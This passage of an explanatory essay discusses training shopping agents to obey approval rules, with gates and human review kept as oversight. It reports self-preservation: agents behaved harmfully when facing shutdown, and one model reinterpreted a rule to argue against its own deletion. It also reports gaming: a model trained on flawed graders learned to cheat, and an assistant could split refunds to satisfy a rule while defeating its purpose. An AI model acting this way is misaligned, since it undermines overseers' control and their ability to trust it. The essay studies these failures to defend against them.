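The same approach reduced harmful behavior in tests where an agent faced being shut down, from 54% to 7% for one model and from 68% to 5% for another. Models that had learned only rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for example by arguing that their own deletion was an irreversible action of the kind a rule was meant to prevent. The shop could therefore train first on documents explaining that approval exists so that a person looks at large losses, and then on the checker's scores. It is uncertain whether the lesson would survive the second step, because AgentLTL trains with reinforcement learning and The Decoder notes that Li and colleagues had not tested their method against it. The benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents did survive reinforcement learning, but the rewards they used also favored harmless behavior.

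Flawed scoring could teach a model to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, except when the researchers presented a harmful request as something that would be graded. A habit of obeying rules might be just as narrow, so an assistant trained on a checker could be careful only when a task resembles its training.

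AgentLTL's tests can't show whether a model follows the letter of a rule or its purpose, because in the arithmetic tasks the purpose is to follow the procedure. A better test would train an assistant on R2 and then offer it ways to satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose, such as splitting a refund or using a new store-credit tool. The shop would have to keep those cases out of training, or the model could learn the answers to the test.

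### Keeping the gate after training

AgentLTL's trained model still broke rules carrying 22.5% of the weight on the full benchmark, so that result doesn't justify removing a gate. Even a much better score would be only statistical evidence that a model follows the rules. In the example of 100,000 runs, removing the gate after training would raise harms from 25 to 75. Keeping it would disrupt the agent's work less than before, since a well-trained model proposes fewer forbidden actions.

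Elkoussy and Perez see an advantage in using one set of rules for scoring, blocking and training, because the three stay consistent. But a mistake in the rules then affects all three. If the rules permit split refunds, the gate will allow them, training may encourage them, and the test will count them as correct. So the shop should keep some tests separate from the rules, including a sample of conversations that people read for harms nobody has written down.

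The gate is also easier to correct than the model. If the shop replaces R2 with R5, which counts all refunds on an order, the gate can enforce the new rule on the next call, but the model may keep proposing two payments of $75 until somebody retrains it.
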